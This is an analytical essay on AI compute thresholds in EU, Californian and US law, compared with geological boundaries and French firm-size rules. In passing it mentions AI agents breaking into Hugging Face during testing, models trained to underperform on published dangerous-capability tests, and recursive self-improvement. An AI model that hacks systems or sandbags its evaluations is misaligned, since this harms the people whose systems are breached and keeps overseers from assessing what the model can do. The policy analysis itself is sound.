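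Garicano and colleagues estimate the rules' total cost to France at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The higher figure assumes that minimum wages and unions limit how far wages fall, so some people lose their jobs instead. Workers lost most, and small firms gained because they could pay lower wages without taking on the duties.

Most of the cost may not have come from the clustering at 49. In the case where wages could fall freely, complying with the rules accounted for nearly all of the 1.3%, and the distortion of firm sizes accounted for only 0.02% of GDP. The compliance cost is a pure loss only if works councils and safety committees bring no benefits. The economists saw no sign that workers accepted lower pay in return for them, but acknowledge there may be wider benefits, such as fewer accidents.

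The clustering is in dispute. The tax records contain the number of employees each firm declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated that number from payroll records, using the same definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to declare one too few, and firms with 51 to declare two too few, as expected if they were aiming for 49. Compliance seemed to follow the declared number. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared number passed 49.

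If this is right, many firms grew past the threshold but reported sizes below it. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) adds that the threshold may have had little effect on growth and may therefore have cost less than earlier studies found.

Garicano and his co-authors had considered misreporting and thought it could not be a major factor. They pointed to heavy penalties and to the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009. They also said that payroll data gave similar estimates of the tax, because the estimates depend mainly on the lower line for larger firms and less on the spike. That defence of the method is fair, but the payroll evidence still makes the 3.4% figure hard to accept, because the calculation assumes that firms above the threshold obeyed the rules. On either account, firms reacted to the threshold, and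 the dispute is over whether they mostly limited their hiring or the number of workers they declared.

A similar study of compute thresholds isn't possible yet. Epoch AI has listed only 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and many of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cluster of models a few per cent below the threshold would be impossible to detect. Any French firms that stopped growing at 49 employees were also an unwanted side effect of the labour laws, whereas a smaller training run may mean a less dangerous model.

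Even so, the prospect of such reactions weakens the case for a single marker, because once heavy duties depend on a number, it partly reflects how companies have responded to those duties. The French case also suggests that regulators should check the figures they receive, but the EU currently relies on each developer's own estimate.

### Revising a line

A name is more useful if everyone keeps using it in the same way, which is a good reason for the ten-year rule that protects ratified golden spikes. Ratified spikes can still be changed, though critics sometimes call them immutable. On 24 January 2024, the IUGS (2024) unanimously ratified a revised spike for the base of the Aeronian, a stage of the Silurian period, 15 days after the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS) sent it the proposal. Eight weeks later, the IUGS upheld the rejection of the Anthropocene. The ICS's statutes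 even allow a task group to consider abandoning an existing stage and selecting a new one.

Protecting a compute threshold from change for ten years would make it useless. Past language models give a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. If that continues, it will fall about 30,000-fold in a decade. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 3 × 10²¹, far below the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. The rate may well slow, but at the bottom of the estimated range, 1.8 times a year, the compute needed would still fall about 360-fold.

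Legislators planned for thresholds to become outdated by letting the European Commission amend the EU's threshold and requiring California's Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year. This strengthens the case for a single number, because a rough figure does less harm if it can soon be corrected. But someone has to make the correction, and the EU's threshold was the same in July 2026 as in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, it would have fallen about fifteenfold in that time.

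Frequent revision makes large training runs harder to plan, because developers plan them well in advance and the threshold might change before a run ends. That removes some of the advantage Kaplow sees in rules, that people can easily find out what they require. Revision causes problems for geologists too. When the base of a stage moves to a different level, anyone reading an older paper that places a fossil near that base may have to check which definition the paper used. AI researchers would have less trouble, since 10²⁵ operations will be the same quantity whether or not it remains a legal threshold.

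### Voters, officials and exceptions

The specialists who vote in the ICS's subcommissions are elected, according to the Geological Society's *Current representation on the International Commission on Stratigraphy*. When the Anthropocene vote led to complaints, the review stayed within the profession. The IUGS told its General Assembly that its own executive and geoethics committee had looked into the process. In its ruling, the IUGS cited the voters' long experience and wide expertise in the geology of the Quaternary, the period that includes the Holocene.

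Expertise is a good reason to trust geologists on whether plutonium can mark a level in a lake bed. But setting a compute threshold also means deciding how much risk the public should accept and how much companies should spend to reduce it, and AI specialists have no special authority over those decisions. Legislators answer to voters for such choices, and courts can review how agencies use the powers legislators give them.

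Schauer is interested in rules largely because they divide up power. A police officer who may fine anyone driving above 55 miles an hour can measure speeds, but cannot decide which speed is too fast or excuse a driver who had a good reason. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" has far more discretion. In the AI Act, legislators chose the 10²⁵ threshold and left the Commission to judge exceptional cases.

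A golden spike's boundary has no exceptions, so a layer just above it belongs to the younger unit even if everything in it is typical of the older one. Laws often allow exceptions. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog corrects the rule's over-inclusion, and one who turns away a bear corrects its under-inclusion. Schauer suggests that the waiter seems to claim more authority in turning away the bear, because this extends the rule to an animal the sign does not mention. The AI Act allows both kinds of correction. It expressly lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, so the Commission has a better claim to extend the rule than the waiter has.

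Exceptions strengthen the case for a single number, since an official can correct its worst errors without moving the line for everyone. But they also bring back some of the drawbacks of a standard, because the developer has to argue for an exception, the Commission has to judge the argument, and neither can be sure of the result in advance. The EU limits these problems by requiring strong evidence against the presumption. California doesn't allow exceptions for individual models, so its number has to be right more often.

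### What both kinds of line can do

Despite these differences, golden spikes and compute thresholds are both conventions that help people coordinate, and neither has to be at a natural break to be useful. Geologists in Tunisia and Argentina can agree on where the Cenozoic begins even if they disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Similarly, Meta and the European Commission can agree that a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold without agreeing on how dangerous it is.

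But people also need to agree on what the line is for. Kolber imagines a hundred women standing in order of height, and someone who has to decide where "tall" begins without knowing why. The purpose could be reaching a high shelf or playing professional basketball. One person might count the tallest 10% and another the tallest 40%, and measuring the women more accurately would not settle their disagreement. The AWG could trace plutonium to a single year, but its critics wanted the word "Anthropocene" to include the first farmers. Similarly, even if the European Commission knew the exact training compute of every model, it would still have to decide whether its threshold should follow the most advanced models or dangerous abilities.

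## What could replace or supplement a single compute number?

Most people who want to change the compute thresholds would still keep some kind of threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out its recommendations. The report advises lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before they choose a threshold. It also recommends that they be able to update the number and, if necessary, replace the metric.

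The report's list of the most capable models of March 2025 shows why the metric might need replacing. It includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model of that size would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and 520 trillion to reach California's 10²⁶. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. QwQ-32B was therefore almost certainly not a "frontier model" under the California law that followed the report.

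Reformers have six main options. They can raise or lower the compute threshold, update it by a formula or on a timetable, combine it with other markers, test what models can do, regulate companies instead of models, or increase duties in steps.

### A higher number in Europe

The European Commission can raise its threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany urged it to do so in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the classification. The AI Act already provides one, but only for models that "exceptionally" pose no systemic risk, so the suggestion matters only if the new route would be easier.

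Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would remove only about half of the covered models at the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. Some of the models removed would still pose risks. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so under the higher threshold the Commission would have had to designate them individually to cover them.

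The Commission planned to brief member states on the threshold in September 2025. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Center for Data Innovation described it in late August, and there is no sign that it had changed by early December.

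The Digital Omnibus, which reopened the AI Act in 2026, left the compute threshold unchanged partly because the Commission preferred to keep it separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. Raposo (2026) says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus as a whole only gave Brussels more time. Predictability probably mattered too, since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and a change shortly before then would have altered who had to comply. There is also disagreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher number for economic reasons, while concern about dangerous abilities favours a lower one.

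### A lower number in Washington

In the United States, the debate is over whether a federal law should use California's compute threshold or a lower one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, copies California's definition and its 10²⁶ threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A rival bill drafted by Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

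David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the lower figure in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that small firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb than the big laboratories would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line.

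The word "eventually" matters because most start-ups can't currently afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Commission has estimated costs tens of millions of euros. If such a run costs €30 million now and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, it would cost about €5 million in five years, and many more companies could afford it. A start-up that adapts somebody else's large model could come under the bill sooner, depending on whether the original training counts towards its total.

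Amodei's case for a federal law, as EconoTimes summarises it, concerns biological attacks, widespread job losses and the loss of human control. Those are reasons to have a law, but they don't justify a threshold of 10²⁵ or answer Sacks on costs. Anthropic's disclosure about its own models is a better answer. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, not a hundred, and a law with California's threshold would not cover them. Anthropic could also answer the point about small firms by proposing to limit the heaviest duties to large developers, with a revenue condition like California's $500 million. A start-up could then cross 10²⁵ without taking on those duties.

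Both sides have money at stake. Venture capitalists profit when start-ups grow quickly, and compliance costs could slow that growth. Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, can absorb costs that would hurt a small rival. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter that accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The letter's signatories include people who rarely agree about AI, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

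Anthropic already faces a threshold of 10²⁵ in Europe, so the same threshold in the United States would add less to its costs than to those of a competitor that sells only there. But the lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under American rules. If the company only wanted to burden its rivals, it could have asked for a threshold that most of its own models fall below.

Two other House bills were in progress in November. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a minimum federal standard that states could exceed. It would also add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more powerful successor. Three other representatives previewed a SAFE AI Act on the same day. The risk from recursive self-improvement could arise inside a company months before it releases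 a product, so it is more important that any definition of a frontier model cover models still in training.

### Tying the number to the frontier

A legislature could avoid repeated debates over the number by writing a formula into the law, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run known at the start of each year. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run, so the regulated group would stay small.

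That formula suits a law about the most advanced models. A law about a fixed level of danger would need one that lowers the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that the largest run of 2026 took 10²⁷ FLOP, that the largest run grows fivefold a year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Starting both formulas at 10²⁶ gives these thresholds:

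| Year | A tenth of the largest run | Falling with efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 2027 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 14 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 196 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 200. Lawmakers who choose a formula therefore have to decide what the threshold is for, which the AI Act's drafters avoided doing.

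A formula also needs good data. Companies seldom publish their training compute, and the figure of 10²⁷ for 2026 is partly guesswork. A single enormous run could raise the threshold for everybody, even if the model was no better than its competitors, as was reportedly the case with Grok 4. Using the third- or fifth-largest run would make the index steadier. The EU's legal definition contains the idea of an index, since it compares models with "the most advanced" ones, but none of the enacted laws sets a compute threshold by formula.

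Officials could instead revise the number on a schedule. California's yearly review is meant to deal with "scope creep", the law firm Orrick's term in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) for more models crossing the threshold over time. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced this power with the annual report to lawmakers. The change kept the decision with legislators, but an outdated number stays in force until they pass another bill.

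*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls the underlying difficulty an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. A fixed review date limits the harm from an early mistake, provided that somebody acts on the findings.

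### Combining markers

Lawmakers can combine two markers with "and" or with "or", and the choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 8 of the 10 and also 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A second marker covers 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the harmless ones. If the two markers make their mistakes independently, the expected results are:

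| Rule | Dangerous models covered, of 10 | Harmless models covered, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 18 |
| Second marker alone | 8 | 9 |
| Compute and second marker | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Compute or second marker | 9.6 | 25.2 |

A rule that requires both markers exempts nearly all the harmless models but misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. Accepting either marker covers almost every dangerous model but also regulates over a quarter of the harmless ones. Real markers are rarely independent. For example, companies with high revenue tend to train large models, so a revenue test adds less information than the second marker does in this example.

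California's full duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. The amendments that ended the Attorney General's role also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold protects more start-ups but also exempts more well-funded companies with few customers.

California's latest advisers want to close that gap. The state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026, after Newsom ordered a review of its AI safety laws. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, welcomed the report's advice on scope. By AVERI's account, the report recommends that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project,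 an advocacy group, also counted "fixing scoping in existing state laws" among the report's proposals. Under the change, a company could meet either the revenue test or an investment test.

Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible marker, and the EU uses it as one of several criteria for designating models. This number is a reasonable guide to how many people a fault could affect. But a developer knows it only after release, and a model with very few users can still be dangerous.

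Extra markers also make laws harder to align, and New York gave up its own to match California.

### Testing what models can do

A law could stop using compute as a proxy and instead cover any model that performs well enough on tests of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer systems. Distilled or unusually efficient models would then not escape the law just because they took less compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define covered models this way, in consultation with companies, and to keep the definition up to date.

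The US government has already acted on models' capabilities without using a compute threshold. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concern about their hacking abilities. In both cases, however, the government acted after the developer had built the models.

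A developer also needs to know what the test is. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to publish it. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because developers could train models to do badly on a published test, and detailed questions about weapons could help people who want to build them. But a company that can't see the test or the pass mark can't work out in advance whether the law will apply to it.

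Even a public test gives uncertain results near the threshold. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. If the tasks are independent, a model that solves 47% of such tasks on average would reach 50 by chance about 31% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of reaching 500 falls to about 3%. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Repeated attempts more than tripled the DeepSeek model's score on software bugs, so a legal test would have to fix the number of attempts and the tools allowed.

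Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science. Staff are also scarce. The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 165 of the models that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2028 were on the EU market, a unit that size would have four or five models per person.

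Private evaluators could supplement a compute number. California has passed a law on independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. The state's November report proposes making such checks compulsory. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised that proposal but noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the evaluators and who pays them. Those decisions matter because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

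The harder problem is deciding which models to test. Thousands of organisations train AI models, and testing every model for dangerous abilities would waste most of the effort. A capability rule therefore needs an easy way to select the models worth testing, and compute is still the obvious candidate. Heim recommended it for this limited purpose.

### Regulating the developer

A law that regulates companies can cover their unreleased models and internal use of AI, regardless of how much compute each model took. This matters because some of the most worrying events of 2026 happened inside companies before any release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. A company's status under such a law also changes slowly, so its managers usually know which rules apply.

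California's November report moves in this direction. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommends state standards that "all AI companies must follow". Companies would need independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down and could cap recursive self-improvement. Together, the summary and AVERI's account give the report two levels of scope. One is a baseline for every AI company, and the other is the category of large frontier developers, which companies could enter through research spending as well as revenue. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to turn the recommendations into law.

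A proposed California ballot measure would also apply to companies. It would create an AI Safety Commission with power over "frontier AI companies", meaning organisations that do substantial AI research and development in the state and exceed certain thresholds of scale (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, he said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not say which ones. They would have to publish monthly reports, limit the share of their computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement, and wait before using new models to train others. The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, far more often than the legislature is likely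 to revise SB 53.

A rule that covers the five fastest AI companies would stay current as companies rise and fall, but someone would have to rank them. "Fastest" could refer to spending, test scores or the speed of internal research, and the sixth company might be only slightly behind the fifth.

The main weakness of regulating developers is that danger does not always come from large companies. A small firm could distil a model from a larger one and stay outside the rules, however capable that model was. A baseline for all AI companies would close that gap but revive Sacks's complaint about the cost to small firms. Large companies also train many harmless models, and applying every duty to each one would waste effort. A company might also move its riskiest work into a separate firm, though SB 53 makes this harder by counting the revenue of affiliates.

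### Letting duties rise in steps

The geologists who wanted to treat the Anthropocene as an event thought that a long, uneven change did not need a formal start. The nearest legal counterpart is a law that adds duties as models become larger or more capable. Such a law would still need thresholds, since a company has to know when each duty begins, but no single threshold would have to separate ordinary models from dangerous ones.

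Some laws already impose duties in steps. The EU has one step at roughly 10²³ FLOP and another at 10²⁵. In California, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold publishes what a California Assembly analysis calls "a high-level transparency report". A developer that also meets the revenue threshold must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. Adding more steps would make each one smaller. If the duties cost a developer $10 million in total, five equal steps would add $2 million each, instead of the full $10 million at a single threshold.

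Some duties don't need steps because they can grow in proportion. If a law required developers to spend 1% of their training budget on safety tests, a developer would owe about 2% more for a run of 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one of 9.9 × 10²⁴. Kolber favours smooth rules of this sort. Becker's proposed cap is partly proportional because it limits a share of each company's computing power rather than a fixed amount. Other duties, such as reporting an incident or having a shutdown procedure, are all or nothing.

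With more steps, lawmakers have more thresholds to set and revise, and companies may cluster below each one, as French firms seem to have done at 49 employees. The clustering should be weaker if each step adds little burden. Low steps also cover many small developers, so the duties at those steps have to be light, perhaps no more than a short form. And if the steps depend only on compute, a dangerous model trained with little compute gets the lightest duties. A law can avoid this by moving a model up a step when it does well on a dangerous-capability test.

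### One model under all six options

Suppose a young Californian company that also sells in Europe trains a model in 2027 with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model matches the best models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The company had revenue of $200 million last year but spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI research, and it has never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under today's rules, the EU would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, but California would not count it as a frontier model.

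The table applies one or two versions of each option. The $1 billion figure in the spending test is invented, since lawmakers would have to choose their own.

| Option | Version | Covers the model? | When the developer would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the number | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | When planning the run |
| Move the number | 10²⁶ FLOP | No | When planning the run |
| Use a formula | A tenth of the largest run (5 × 10²⁶ in 2027) | No | When the state publishes the year's figure |
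| Use a formula | Falling with efficiency (3.6 × 10²⁵ in 2027) | Yes | When the state publishes the year's figure |
| Combine markers | Over 10²⁵ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No | Before training, from last year's accounts |
| Combine markers | Over 10²⁵ FLOP and a high test score | Yes | After testing |
| Test capability | A high test score | Yes | After testing |
| Regulate developers | Over $500 million in revenue | No | From last year's accounts |
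| Regulate developers | Over $1 billion in research spending | Yes | From last year's accounts |
| Use steps | Notice and tests above 10²⁵ FLOP, audits after a high score | Yes | Before training for the first duties, after testing for the audits |

The delay before testing could be long. With 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the training would take

(5 × 10²⁵) ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 million seconds

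or about 72 days. A developer that waited for a test of the finished model would learn only after day 72 that it had something worth stealing. Testing unfinished versions along the way would shorten the delay, but the developer would need a reason to start testing, and under the stepped version the compute threshold supplies one.

Several of the answers would change if the developer were larger. If the company had more than $500 million in revenue, it would come under both of the rules that use revenue. If it had also trained an earlier model above 10²⁶ FLOP, California would already regulate it as a large frontier developer, although the new model would still not be a frontier model.

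A smaller training run would change the result more. If the same company reached the same test scores with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would fall below every compute threshold in the table, including the first step of the stepped version. The rule on research spending would still cover the company. A capability test would cover the model, but only if somebody had decided to test it.
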